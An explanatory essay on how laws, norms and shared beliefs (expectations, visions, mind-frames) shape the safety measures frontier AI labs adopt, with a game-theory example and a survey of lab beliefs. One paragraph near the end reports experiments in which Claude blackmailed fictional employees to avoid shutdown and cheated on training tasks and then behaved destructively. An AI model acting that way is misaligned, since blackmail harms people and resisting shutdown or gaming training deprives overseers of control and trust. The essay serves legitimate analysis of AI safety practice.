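# How shared visions and expectations shape the safety measures that frontier AI labs adopt

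## What are cognitive institutions, and how do they differ from laws and norms?

A cognitive institution is a belief, a category or a habitual way of looking for solutions that the members of a group share and take for granted, and that guides what they do. The idea comes from sociology. Scholars of innovation use it, alongside laws and social norms, to explain why companies develop a technology in some directions and neglect others. The companies that build the most capable AI models make similar choices about safety, such as which tests to run, which safeguards to build and how long to hold a model back. Regulation, the companies' stated norms and their commercial interests all influence those choices. It is harder to tell how much shared beliefs add, partly because they are easily confused with these other influences.

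One such choice arises when a company has finished training a model and finds in its own tests that the model gives real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The filter that should block such answers needs another two months of work, and the company must decide whether to wait for it before releasing the model.

Suppose a statute forbids releasing a model without a working filter and sets a fine. The company's managers ask their lawyers how large and how likely the fine is, and they probably wait, because releasing would cost more. Suppose instead that there is no statute, but the company has publicly promised never to release a model without one. Its staff would be ashamed of the release, and people at other companies would loudly criticize it. The managers wait because they think they should, or because they don't want to face the people who think so.

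A shared belief can shape a decision before anyone considers a penalty or a duty. If everyone at a meeting assumes that a competitor will release an equally capable model within weeks, a two-month delay seems to add no safety, and perhaps nobody proposes one. Similarly, nobody proposes releasing a model early without its filter if everyone assumes that such a model is unfinished, like a car without brakes.

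### Three kinds of rule

"Institution" here means a shared rule that guides behaviour. In everyday English the word also covers organisations such as banks and universities, and innovation researchers have confused the two meanings. Geels (2004), in *From sectoral systems of innovation to socio-technical systems*, quotes colleagues who list professional societies and government agencies as institutions, and proposes the term "rules" to avoid this confusion. For example, the assumptions that members of a trade association share about their customers are an institution, but the association itself is an organisation.

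Geels took his classification from the sociologist W. Richard Scott, who in 1995 divided institutions into regulative, normative and cognitive "pillars". The table shows the parts of the classification that matter for AI companies, with "formal rule" in place of Scott's "regulative".

| | Formal rule | Norm | Cognitive rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Laws, sanctions, standards, incentive structures | Values, duties, role expectations, codes of conduct | Beliefs, problem agendas, categories, search heuristics |
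| Why people comply | Expedience | Social obligation | They take the rule for granted |
| Mechanism | Coercion | Normative pressure, such as shaming | Imitation and learning |
| Basis of legitimacy | Legal sanction | Moral approval | Cultural support; the rule seems conceptually correct |

Geels takes his examples from nuclear reprocessing and metal plating. Contracts with foreign customers committed British Nuclear Fuels to a particular reprocessing plant. Binding contracts are formal rules, as laws are. Metal-plating firms followed a norm when they avoided mentioning the environment in meetings with customers because they felt it was improper. But the firms also thought their customers cared more about consistent quality, and Geels counts beliefs about what customers want as cognitive rules, so his example of a norm also involves a cognitive rule.

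*Technological Frames* (Orlikowski and Gash, 1993) illustrates a cognitive rule with a story from earlier research about Facit, a maker of mechanical calculators. The company's executives were so sure their machines were superior that they could not see electronic calculators as a real threat until Facit was close to failure. Neither a law nor anyone's disapproval plays a part in the story.

One rough way to tell laws, norms and cognitive institutions apart is by what happens to people who go against them. Someone who breaks a law risks a fine, and someone who breaks a norm gets reproachful looks. Someone who goes against a cognitive rule mostly puzzles others, who think the proposal makes no sense or belongs in some other conversation. Scott calls the logic of this cognitive pillar "orthodoxy".

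The textbook chapter *How Are Organizations Shaped by Broader Social-Political-Cultural Processes* argues that cognitive elements underlie laws and norms, because nobody can write a law or hold a norm without categories to write it in. It also argues that cognitive elements are the hardest to change, whereas laws are visible, more superficial and easier to redesign. The first claim is persuasive. A law against releasing models that pose "severe risks" can do little until people agree on what a severe risk is. The second claim holds less clearly for some cognitive rules, particularly beliefs about the future.

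The same chapter cites the sociologists Meyer and Rowan, who argue that a widely held belief can govern the behaviour of people who do not hold it themselves, as long as each of them "knows" that everyone else does. A belief in an unstoppable race could therefore steer a company even if half the staff privately doubt it, and a survey of private opinions might not detect its influence.

The three pillars are analytical distinctions, and any mature setting contains all of them. Economists and political scientists tend to focus on formal rules, sociologists on norms, and anthropologists and organisation theorists on cognition. An anthropologist who looks for shared beliefs in an AI company will surely find some, but finding them does not show that they affected the company's decisions.

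### Systems, actors and regimes

Geels distinguishes rules from systems and actors. Systems are the material and other resources used to make and use a technology, and actors are the people and organisations who maintain and change those systems. In AI, the system includes chips, data centres, trained models, know-how and capital. The actors are the AI companies, their investors and customers, regulators and outside evaluators. Rules coordinate what actors do without fully determining it, and actors maintain or change the rules through their actions.

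Geels separates these parts so that each can affect the others. He compares the result to a game whose rules change during play, and uses cars as an example. Public authorities want cleaner vehicles but do not know how strict a standard the industry could meet. Carmakers want to avoid strict rules while displaying good will. When one company decides to sell a cleaner car, the authorities learn what is feasible and can turn the voluntary measure into a formal rule that the other companies must follow. An AI company that voluntarily adopts a demanding test could set off the same sequence, whatever its reasons.

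Rules also become part of objects and routines. Geels takes this idea from earlier work on technological regimes by Rip and Kemp, who located rules in engineering practices, procedures and ways of defining problems as well as in people's heads. For example, a lab might run automated tests that check whether each new model helps with weapons or hacking, and check for nothing else. The tests are built on a classification of risks, and the lab keeps using that classification as long as it runs them, even after the engineers who chose it have left.

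Commercial interest does not fit neatly into this scheme. Geels assumes that actors usually try to improve their own position by earning money, gaining market share or controlling resources. Interest is therefore a motive, not a fourth kind of rule. But a company's view of its interests depends on its beliefs about its technology and its rivals, so it is hard to test belief and interest against each other as explanations of its behavior.

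Rules seldom operate alone. Geels calls a linked set of rules a regime and describes it as "semi-coherent". The rules support one another enough that it is hard to change one without altering others, but they can also conflict and leave room for interpretation. Engineers, scientists, policy makers, users and the media each have their own regime, with its own problems and priorities, and these regimes overlap where the groups depend on one another.

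Geels then crosses these groups with the three kinds of rule. For the people who develop and produce a technology, he puts technical standards, product specifications and the expected return on capital among the formal rules. The norms include testing procedures and lines of authority. Among the cognitive rules he places three items that matter a good deal for AI safety:

- *expectations* about what the technology will be able to do;
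- *search heuristics*, or rules of thumb about where to look for a solution, such as reaching for a filter on a model's answers before considering a less capable model;
- *problem agendas*, the problems that a group considers worth working on, which may include a model escaping human control and leave out its effect on wages, or the reverse.

He calls this sorting a first attempt, and some of the placements are open to dispute. For example, he counts a company's sense of itself ("what company are we?") as a norm, but it could equally be a cognitive rule, since an answer such as "we are the careful ones" expresses both a duty and a factual belief. The word "expectation" is also ambiguous. Role expectations in Scott's normative pillar concern how people ought to behave, but from here on "expectation" is used only in the cognitive sense, to mean a belief about what will happen.

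The theory was built on nuclear plants and metal plating, and frontier AI is a much younger industry. Geels uses the term "niche" for a protected space in which people try out something new before its rules have settled. His examples include experiments with electric cars in European cities in the 1990s, when nobody was sure which battery was best or how people would use the vehicles. People put effort into a niche because of their expectations about its future, as they have little else to go on. Safety practice for advanced AI looked rather like this in 2023, with few fixed rules, which is a reason to think that beliefs mattered more there than they would in an old industry.

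Geels, however, estimates that shared rules change over years or decades, while competitive moves take months or years. He suggests that analysts may treat the rules as roughly constant over short periods. A belief that a few companies adopted two years ago may not have had time to become a rule in his sense, and may just be a popular opinion.

### Mind-frames, visions and expectations

Cognitive rules vary in scope. A *mind-frame* is a set of linked cognitive rules that a group uses to interpret a technology: what sort of thing it is, what can go wrong with it and where remedies are likely to lie. A *dominant vision* is narrower. It is the picture of the technology's future that most people in a field act on. An *expectation* is narrower still. It is a belief, which people can state and revise, about what the technology or a rival will do.

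An engineer is using a mind-frame when they think of AI as a capability that becomes dangerous past certain measurable points, and therefore try to make it safe by measuring those points. The belief that somebody will soon build machines more capable than any human is a vision. The belief that a particular competitor will have a comparable model by June is an expectation, which can be checked by July.

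*Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy* (Borup and Konrad, 2004) suggests that in some fields visions and expectations form a hierarchy. A few very general ones cover most of the people involved, and more local ones, tied to particular groups and uses, follow from them. The paper leaves open whether a given field has a single vision or several in competition, so calling one vision dominant always requires evidence. It also points out that visions contain roles, usually for developers and users and often for the government, and that people can start acting out these roles well before the future arrives.

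The hierarchy helps explain why a failed forecast can change so little. Someone who expected a rival's model in June and sees it in December corrects the date and keeps the vision. But the whole hierarchy can also collapse. Borup and Konrad describe cycles of hype and disappointment in which expectations strengthen, lose their power to coordinate people, sometimes suddenly, and later return in the same form or another. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that cognitive rules are the hardest to change. That claim probably holds for categories and habits of search, but much less for beliefs about next year.

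People can state and revise an expectation, so whether it counts as a cognitive rule must depend on how the group treats it. Konrad and Böhle write in *Socio-technical futures and the governance of innovation processes* that collective expectations shape in advance which developments people consider relevant, urgent, possible or inevitable. As long as a company's managers regard a rival's release as inevitable, they plan around it without questioning it, and the expectation works as a cognitive rule. Once someone asks for the evidence, it becomes an ordinary forecast again that people can argue about.

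Two related concepts appear often in this literature. Orlikowski and Gash define a *technological frame* as the assumptions, expectations and knowledge that members of an organisation use to understand a technology. Different groups within one organisation may have frames that do not match. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology, uses the term *sociotechnical imaginary* for "collectively held, institutionally stabilised, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people believe science and technology can bring about.

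Jasanoff and Kim first applied the idea to nations. By 2015 Jasanoff had extended it to corporations, social movements and professional societies, according to *Shaping the future*, a review of 306 articles by Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne. The word "desirable" limits the idea, however, because much of what motivates people in AI safety is a future they dread, and a dominant vision can be of such a future.

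In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) extend Jasanoff's concept to cover such fears. They compare three texts: one from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that AI could wipe out humanity; a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen in favour of faster technological progress; and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which concentrates on the communities that technology harms now. They argue that each text narrows the range of policies that seem worth considering. They did not trace any decision back to these texts, so their work is better evidence that rival visions exist than that any of them influences what a company does.

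### Frontier labs and their safety measures

A *frontier lab* is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are clear examples, and Meta and xAI belong to the wider group. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) lists these five companies as having published and updated fuller safety frameworks. There is no sharp line between frontier labs and other AI companies, and which companies qualify changes with each generation of models.

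A *safety measure* is a practice meant to reduce the risk from a model, such as testing for dangerous abilities, building a filter, letting outsiders examine the model or delaying its release. A test that turns out to be useless still counts, because the definition depends on the practice's purpose. A chief executive's statement of alarm is not a safety measure, because it changes nobody's practice. Promises are an intermediate case. A company that promises to stop training under certain conditions has committed to a measure it may never have to take, and it can withdraw the promise without changing anything it does that day.

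Many such promises appear in a *frontier safety framework*, a company's published policy on how it assesses and manages severe risks from its models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation group METR, describes how these policies usually cover testing for severe risks and reducing them through information security, deployment safeguards and accountability practices. METR introduced the concept in 2023, and a company published the first such policy that September. Anthropic calls its policy a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. By March 2025 METR counted twelve companies with such a policy, including the South Korean internet company Naver, so publishing one does not make a company a frontier lab.

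A framework can combine all three kinds of rule. The early ones are closest to norms because companies published them voluntarily, as public statements of what a responsible developer ought to do, and the main penalty for a breach was embarrassment. A law or a contract can turn parts of a framework into formal rules. Every framework also contains written cognitive rules, because the company had to decide which dangers to list and what would count as a sign of them.

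A company can also rewrite its own framework, which it cannot do with a statute. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4, and five date from February 2026 or later. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision-making authority. When a policy sets no numerical threshold and no outsider checks the result, how the company applies it depends a good deal on what people inside already take "unacceptable risk" to mean.

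## How can a shared belief decide which safety measures a lab adopts?

Before a company can adopt a safety measure, somebody there has to think of it, and somebody else has to agree that it addresses a real problem. Shared beliefs can affect both steps. They can also matter later, when managers wonder what their rivals will do or find that the company's policy doesn't cover a case. Economists and sociologists worked out most of these mechanisms separately, for other industries, long before frontier labs existed.

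### Choosing which problems to work on

*Technological paradigms and technological trajectories* (Dosi, 1982) argues that technical progress comes from technical and economic factors acting on each other. Dosi rejected both earlier "demand-pull" theories, in which companies choose among available technologies to meet customers' wants, and "technology-push" theories, in which science delivers new possibilities and economic activity plays almost no part. He called the patterns that result from the interaction technological paradigms. A paradigm is a shared model of which problems matter and what sort of solution to look for. Engineers who share one make fast progress in some directions and hardly notice the others.

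Labs can adopt only the safety measures that someone has developed, so a demand-pull account, in which customers and regulators ask for safer models and labs respond, is incomplete. A lab's shared belief about which risks matter most also affects which measures get developed. Suppose testers find that a model behaves better whenever it can detect that they are watching. A lab focused on dangerous knowledge would treat this as a curiosity, because the model contains the same information about growing pathogens whether or not anyone is watching. A lab worried about models with hidden aims would treat it as an emergency and may have a team working on it a month later, even if both labs have the same customers and are subject to the same laws.

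In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter explained why such agendas last. Firms keep their routines as long as the results are good enough, and when they do look for something better, they tend to look close to what they already do. One of their examples is the DC-3, an airliner of the 1930s. For more than two decades after it appeared, aircraft designers mostly refined the same basic design, a metal plane with low wings and piston engines, although nobody had forbidden other designs. Similarly, if a lab employs forty people to build filters and a filter fails, the lab will probably build another one.

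It is hard to observe this mechanism at work, because much of its effect consists of proposals that nobody made.

### From promise to requirement

Some items reach a lab's agenda because people elsewhere have made promises. In *Promising technology* (1993), van Lente argued that people turn promises about a technology into requirements at several connected levels, from particular projects to a whole culture's faith in technology. His example at the cultural level is the worldwide race to develop high-definition television. Geels's treatment of expectations draws on this work and on a later paper by van Lente and Arie Rip.

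A promise turns into an obligation roughly as follows. Researchers promise that a technology will do something valuable because they need attention and money. Funders and managers put the promise on their agendas. Other people then make plans that depend on somebody keeping it, and soon a company that isn't working on the technology has to explain why. None of this requires anyone to have checked whether the promise was true.

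Shared expectations could lead labs to adopt interpretability research, which tries to work out what a model is doing from its internal workings. If prominent researchers promised that it would reliably detect lying within three years, funders and job applicants would ask labs about it. A lab without an interpretability team would start to look negligent, so it would hire one. The promise would have led the lab to adopt a safety measure that might or might not work. Expectations can also weaken safety measures. If people expect AI to do the work of human researchers within two years, a company may feel obliged to have the data centres ready in time, and a long delay for testing begins to look like a missed deadline.

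Joly argues in *On the economics of techno-scientific promises* that a promise needs an urgent problem and credibility to have this effect. People have to regard the problem as urgent, and credibility depends on the record and connections of whoever makes the promise as well as on the evidence. The urgency often comes from competition. In Europe, Joly finds a recurrent fear of lagging behind and the argument that latecomers will have no place at all. Urgency can also come from a moral claim. In December 2004 the US Undersecretary of Commerce for Technology told a nanotechnology conference that the technology might feed the hungry and let the blind see, and that choosing to halt it could therefore only be unethical. Such a claim puts people who want to wait in the position of having to defend their character before they can argue for waiting.

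The words used to express a shared belief also help it shape a lab's choices. In *Forceful Futures*, Van Lente (2000) used the linguist McGee's term "ideograph" for an abstract word that commits a community to a vague goal and justifies the use of power to pursue it. "Progress" is the usual example. "Safety" seems to play this role in AI, since every lab can support it without agreeing on what it requires.

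A promise is strongest when it looks like a law of nature. Moore's Law, the observation that chips get denser at a steady rate, is man-made, but Joly points out that the word "law" suggests nobody can escape the future it describes. He adds that such a forecast comes close to fulfilling itself if people supply enough money and effort, and compares this to the sociologist Robert Merton's bank, which collapses because its customers expect it to. If labs believe that no rival will ever wait, that belief could fulfil itself in the same way. Technologies also improve as people use them, so options that nobody supports early on tend to disappear. In Joly's example, investment in genetically modified crops shut out ecological farming methods that might have done a lot of good. Similarly, a safety method that only works on a differently built model gets harder to adopt with each year that labs work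 on the usual kind.

Promises do fail, though. Disappointment with gene therapy led the US Food and Drug Administration and others to reassess the promise of biotechnology as a whole. Joly also suspects that broader promises provoke stronger opposition, so a broad promise is poor evidence that companies will act on it.

### Copying under uncertainty

In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, DiMaggio and Powell (1983) asked why organisations in the same field look so much alike. They pointed to political pressure and the need for legitimacy, and to professionalisation, since people with the same training tend to organise things the same way. They also pointed to imitation, which they regarded as a standard response to uncertainty. *Institutional Isomorphism*, a Talking About Organizations podcast episode about the paper, describes imitation as an inexpensive way to cope with uncertainty and avoid standing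 out in the wrong ways.

Suppose a lab wants outsiders to test its model before release, but nobody knows how long such testing should take. A respected rival gives its testers two weeks, so the lab does too. If the model later causes harm, the managers can at least say they did what the leading companies do. After a few more labs follow, two weeks becomes the normal period, even though there may never have been a reason for it, and a lab that allows only three days is expected to explain why.

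Geels notes that firms copy the routines of *successful* firms. This makes sense for manufacturing methods, because a bad routine hurts a firm's financial results. It is a less reliable way to choose safety tests, because a lab can succeed commercially with tests that detect very little, and other labs may then copy those tests.

Similar practices are weak evidence that labs copied each other. Two labs might both allow two weeks for testing because a regulator hinted at it, or because their testers trained together before some of them changed employers.

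### When the rules run out

Hingl and Shera (2025), in *Ideas, institutions, and incompleteness*, build a theory on the fact that written rules never cover every case. They argue that a rule works when people who know it can predict what others will do and, given that prediction, have no reason to deviate. They call an institution incomplete when its rules fail to produce such predictions, and they call the resulting moments "awkward", a word they apply to both a crass remark at a dinner party and a constitutional crisis.

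Their best example is an 1893 baseball game in which a fielder deliberately failed to make an easy play to gain his team a larger advantage. The rules allowed it, but the umpire called the opposing player out anyway because he judged that the trick violated the spirit of the game. With no good answer in the rules, he relied on an idea about what they were for. His decision soon entered the rule book as the infield fly rule.

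Hingl and Shera argue that ideas work in such moments by supplying a focal point, the economist Thomas Schelling's term for a choice that stands out enough for people to settle on it without discussing it. For example, two people who must meet in New York but cannot communicate might both go to Grand Central Station at noon.

For an AI company, the awkward moment might come when its framework requires certain safeguards before *release*, and its engineers want to use an unreleased model inside the company to run experiments. Hingl and Shera distinguish three outcomes, and each is easy to imagine here:

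- The staff agree that the point was always to contain dangerous capabilities, so they apply the safeguards to internal use as well. The framework comes out stronger.
- They agree that the company's research has to come first and treat internal use as exempt. The framework takes a sharp turn.
- They don't agree on anything. Each team does what it likes, and people stop consulting the framework.

All three have the same framework text, but they differ in which idea people use and whether everyone uses the same one.

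Hingl and Shera also list features that help a group through such moments, including a hierarchy, an impartial judge, a founding document and a habit of discussing why the rules exist. Hierarchy complicates any explanation based on *shared* beliefs, because a chief executive can settle the question of internal use in one meeting, and the idea that fills the gap may then be one person's. The theory is also untested on this point. Hingl and Shera give illustrations and do not count how often ideas fill the gaps and how often power does. But they expect ideas to matter most where new situations arise in quick succession, as happens in frontier AI.

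### Working on other people's expectations

People also try to change what others expect, which some researchers call "expectation work". Three information-systems scholars in Finland and Germany studied it in the European Union's plans for responsible AI. They found four main expectations in five EU documents from 2018 to 2020: trust is the foundation of responsible AI, ethics and competitiveness support each other, Europe should follow its own values, and Europe will lead the world in this area. They then interviewed 15 developers, researchers and consultants and compared their answers with the documents. The answers fell into five types.

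| Type | What the person does with an expectation | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing | Repeats it | A legal expert stressed how much trust matters to individuals and companies |
| Translating | Works out how to put it into practice | A researcher wanted a professional association to oversee AI auditors |
| Extending | Adds something new to the vision | A developer imagined consumers steering the field through what they buy |
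| Scrutinizing | Asks whether it is clear and coherent | A developer doubted that anyone can define even ethical software |
| Rooting | Confronts it with practical obstacles | A developer observed that commercial interest often beats transparency |

The interviewees mostly just repeated the expectation about trust. Nobody simply repeated the one about European leadership, which they extended, translated or disputed.

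People inside a lab can use a shared belief to push for different decisions. Suppose managers often say that careful companies win customers. A safety team can translate this into a checklist that every model must pass before release. A sales manager can tie it to a specific case by mentioning a large customer who will sign with whichever company delivers first. Both are trying to shape what their colleagues will take for granted at the next meeting, and both have something to gain, so a stated expectation may not be sincere.

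The study shows how people respond to expectations, but not whether their responses had any effect, because the researchers did not go back to see whether the EU's expectations had changed.

### A lab that can hold or proceed

A small calculation shows when a belief about a rival should change a lab's decision, and how laws and norms alter the answer. The lab in the earlier example, whose filter needs another two months, can hold its model back or release it now, and a rival with a similar model faces the same choice. The numbers below are invented and represent how good each outcome is for the lab, counting money, reputation and safety together.

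| | Rival holds | Rival proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab holds** | 10 | 2 |
| **Lab proceeds** | 8 | 5 |

The lab does best if both labs wait, because it loses no customers and neither model helps anyone build a weapon. It does worst if it waits alone, because it loses customers and the other lab's model still creates the danger.

Let q be the chance, in the lab's own estimation, that the rival holds. The expected payoffs are:

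- holding: 10q + 2(1 − q) = 8q + 2
- proceeding: 8q + 5(1 − q) = 3q + 5

Holding is better when 8q + 2 > 3q + 5, or q > 0.6. A lab that puts the chance of its rival holding at 70% expects 7.6 from holding and 7.1 from proceeding, so it waits. At 50% the figures are 6 and 6.5, so it releases the model, even though only its belief about its rival has changed.

If proceeding carries a penalty F, holding is better when 8q + 2 > 3q + 5 − F, so the threshold for q falls to (3 − F)/5. With a penalty of 1, the lab holds if it thinks the rival is more than 40% likely to hold, and with a penalty of 2, more than 20%. With a penalty above 3, the lab holds whatever it expects the rival to do.

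A law can impose this penalty through fines. A fine of 6 that the authorities impose one time in three is an expected penalty of 2. A norm can impose it through shame, public criticism or the resignation of people the lab would like to keep. These penalties may well be smaller than 3, in which case the norm makes holding easier but does not ensure it. In this example, then, beliefs about rivals should matter most where laws are weak and norms are moderate.

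Even there, a change in belief often doesn't change the lab's decision. If q rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the lab has become far more trusting but still proceeds, whereas a rise from 0.55 to 0.65 reverses its decision. The size of a shift in opinion found in a survey may therefore be a poor guide to whether a lab will change its behaviour.

A law that binds both labs also raises q, because each lab knows that its rival faces the penalty too. Suppose a lab knows nothing about its rival's estimate and considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Without a law, the rival holds only if its estimate is above 0.6, so the lab puts q at 0.4 and proceeds. A penalty F on the lab alone would have to exceed 1 to make it hold. If both labs face the penalty, the rival's threshold drops as well and q rises to (2 + F)/5, so any penalty above 0.5, half as much, is enough.

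Such a law resembles the rule about which side of the road to drive on. Once drivers expect each other to keep right, they do so with little need for police. With the payoffs in the table, two labs that expect each other to hold will both hold, because neither gains by proceeding alone. If they expect each other to proceed, both will proceed and get the worse result, because neither gains by holding alone.

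This depends heavily on the value of proceeding alone. If it were 11 instead of 8, the lab would do better by proceeding whatever the rival did, so trusting the rival would not change its choice. Game theorists call the situation with a value of 8 an assurance game and the one with 11 a prisoner's dilemma. People who disagree about whether trust between labs can slow a race may be disagreeing about which game the labs are in.

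The number of rivals also affects how sure the lab must be of each one. If it has four rivals that decide independently, and a single release is enough to spoil the benefit of waiting, then to be 60% sure that all four will wait, it must be about 88% sure of each.

### The options nobody considers

A mind-frame can have more influence than any estimate of q because it determines which options people include in the table, which currently has only two. Suppose the lab could also release the model only to customers it has vetted, and that this would be worth 7 whatever the rival does. Vetted release is then the best choice when q is below 0.625, and holding is the best choice above that. With this third option in the table, releasing the model to everyone, which is the most dangerous option, is never the best choice at any level of trust. But a lab whose staff think of release as all or nothing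 will never add the third option.

The payoffs also depend on the mind-frame. Mutual waiting has a payoff of 10 if people at the lab take the danger seriously and count avoiding it as a benefit. Someone who thinks a weapon-maker would learn nothing new from the model would consider the two-month wait wasted. Others might think their own release is no less serious when a rival also releases, and would put the payoff for both proceeding well below 5.

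Hingl and Shera distinguish behavioural beliefs, which are beliefs about what others will do, from the broader ideas about the world and human nature that people draw on when the rules fail. The belief q is behavioural. A researcher who asks lab managers only about their rivals would learn something about q but miss the ideas that produced the rest of the table.

### Two feedback loops

The calculation also considers a single decision and ignores what came before and after it. Geels, adapting a scheme by the sociologists Tom Burns and Helena Flam, describes two ways the results of companies' moves affect later moves.

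In the faster loop, which Geels calls "actor structuring", a company makes a move, gains or loses money and customers, and adjusts its strategy in response. In the slower loop, "social learning", these moves change the rules that a whole group shares. Companies copy one another, and people compare experiences at conferences, in journals and in professional societies until a new view of what works becomes standard. Shared rules take years or decades to change because the steps are small and experiments often fail, while a company's strategy changes in months or years. Geels's examples include the development of wind turbines and the time it took the public to accept the Walkman, a portable cassette player.

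In the example, q changes mainly through the faster loop. If the rival waits for its filter and loses no customers, the lab can revise its estimate within weeks. The options in the table and the values attached to them change mostly through the slower loop. It would probably take many such episodes, and much discussion of them, before engineers across the field stopped thinking of a delay as a loss.

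Social learning may well run faster in a field with a few leading companies whose staff read the same papers and sometimes change employers. The difference in speed still helps in judging particular cases. When a lab changes a safety measure a few weeks after a rival's release, a revised expectation is a more likely cause than a new mind-frame. The slower loop is the better explanation if several labs begin to treat a previously ignored danger as obvious and keep doing so through changes of management and several generations of models.

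## What do the frontier labs believe, and where do they disagree?

Most of what outsiders know about beliefs inside frontier labs comes from what the companies choose to publish, such as chief executives' essays and official accounts of their approach to safety. The table lists the seven beliefs that bear most directly on safety measures, along with the companies whose public statements come closest to each.

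| Belief | Closest public statements | Measures it favours | Measures it makes look pointless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very capable AI will come soon | Anthropic, OpenAI | Safeguards that can be ready in a year or two | Rules that take many years to agree |
| If a careful lab stops, less careful ones will lead | Anthropic | Chip export controls, laws that bind every lab | A pause by one company |
| Safety research needs frontier models | OpenAI, Anthropic | Interpretability, alignment training, experiments on new models | Purely theoretical work, a halt to training |
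| Tests can measure dangerous capabilities against thresholds | Microsoft, OpenAI, and Anthropic with growing doubts | Capability tests, safeguards that a bad result triggers | Measures against harms that nobody can score |
| Society learns best from gradual release | OpenAI | Early release, monitoring, limited access for risky models | Withholding a model because of what it might do |
| Market incentives and liability are enough | Perhaps Meta and Nvidia, on thin evidence | Safeguards that customers will pay for | Official approval before release |
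| Human control comes before capability | Microsoft | Limits on what models may do alone | Building the most capable system first and adding controls later |

### How soon powerful AI will arrive

In January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that "powerful AI" could be one or two years away and would very probably arrive within a few years. He defines it as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks and can run as millions of copies. He gives two reasons. The first is that AI has improved predictably for a decade as companies added computing power and training. The second is that AI already speeds up work on its own successors by writing much of Anthropic's code, and might build them without help in a year or two. This second reason rests largely on what Amodei sees inside his company,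 although Anthropic has since released some internal data.

OpenAI made a similar forecast in early 2025. It wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do intellectual work as well as people, to start transforming the world within a few years. Microsoft seems to expect slower progress. In its draft code of conduct of September 2026, the company expects AI to surpass people at most tasks "in the next decade", according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Releases AI Code Of Conduct Draft* (2026).

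How soon a lab expects powerful AI affects which safety measures seem worth starting. Congress can take several years to pass a law. A lab that expects powerful AI in ten years can put its effort into legislation and technical standards, but one that expects it in two needs measures it can finish by itself. For example, one goal Amodei set Anthropic for 2026 was to train its model, Claude, so that it almost never goes against the spirit of its "constitution", a document of values that the company uses in training.

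Expecting powerful AI soon doesn't by itself make a lab careful, because a lab that saw no danger in it would buy more chips without taking more precautions.

### If we stop, someone else will build it

Amodei also wrote in January that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was "fundamentally untenable". He argues that the method for building powerful AI is so simple that if one company stopped, others would build it nearly as fast. If all the companies in democratic countries agreed to slow down, he says, authoritarian countries would carry on, because nobody could enforce a halt on them. He also writes that some AI companies have been negligent about models that sexualise children, and he doubts they will do better with models that act against their makers' intentions.

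In the two-lab calculation above, this means setting q, the chance that the rival holds, close to zero. A company that does so has no reason to pause alone but good reason to support measures that weaken or bind its rivals. Amodei wants to deny autocracies advanced chips and the equipment to make them. That would give democracies a lead of a few years, which they could "spend" on building AI more carefully. He also wants a common legal framework for the companies racing each other inside democracies. So in January, months before lab leaders publicly called for a slower pace, he favoured slowing down a little, provided that democracies kept their lead.

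His argument depends on what Chinese companies and their government would do, which he infers from their incentives. AI has such economic and military value that he can't see how anyone would persuade them to stop. The inference is reasonable, but it is not evidence of what people in those companies think.

OpenAI shares some of this worry and lists authoritarian regimes pulling ahead of democratic ones among the dangers of AGI. By contrast, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, rejected "narratives about a race to AGI" when he announced a new team to build superintelligence in November 2025 (Fortune, 2025). But on the same day Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, reported that Microsoft was "joining the race for superintelligence".

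### Learning by building and by releasing

Anthropic and OpenAI both argue that people learn to make advanced models safe by working on advanced models. An early OpenAI research statement, preserved in a forum copy titled *OpenAI's alignment plans*, describes the method as trying to align highly capable systems and finding out what works. By 2025, OpenAI also said that insights from earlier models are useful but not definitive for later ones.

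Amodei thinks that people who don't build AI every day badly underestimate how hard its behaviour is to predict, and he cites several surprising results as evidence. In one experiment, Anthropic's researchers led Claude to believe it was about to be shut down, and it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees responsible. In another, they told Claude not to cheat but trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. It cheated, apparently concluded that it was a bad person, and began to behave destructively in other ways. The researchers solved this with a remedy that would be hard to derive from theory. They told Claude to cheat whenever it could, because that would help them understand the tasks.

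People who accept this argument see a halt to training as self-defeating, because it would also halt much of the safety research. But the argument only shows that researchers need access to advanced models, not that every lab must build its own, or build the next one as fast as possible and sell it to the public.

OpenAI has a separate argument for selling AI to the public. The company used to expect AGI to arrive as a sudden jump. A lab that expects a jump can only practise for it, OpenAI writes, by treating today's systems with more caution than they seem to need. It says this thinking led it to withhold GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of malicious use. It now sees AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. Experience with each system is then the best preparation for the next, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". An older OpenAI statement, *Planning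 for AGI and beyond*, puts more weight on the benefits to the public. It argues that gradual change gives people time to see what AI does and governments time to regulate it.

OpenAI itself connects its safety measures to its forecast of AI progress. It writes that people who expected a sudden jump in AI capabilities saw the release of ChatGPT as bad for safety, while people who expected continuous progress saw it as a chance to learn. By this account, what a lab considers safe depends on what it expects to happen, although a company can also write such an explanation after making the decision for other reasons.

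Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history in this document. He argued that it tips OpenAI towards releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). The disagreement is about the burden of proof. If deployment aids safety, anyone who wants to delay a model has to show that it is dangerous, whereas if deployment is a risk, someone has to show that the model is safe before it is released. A manager who is used to one of these defaults may never notice the other.

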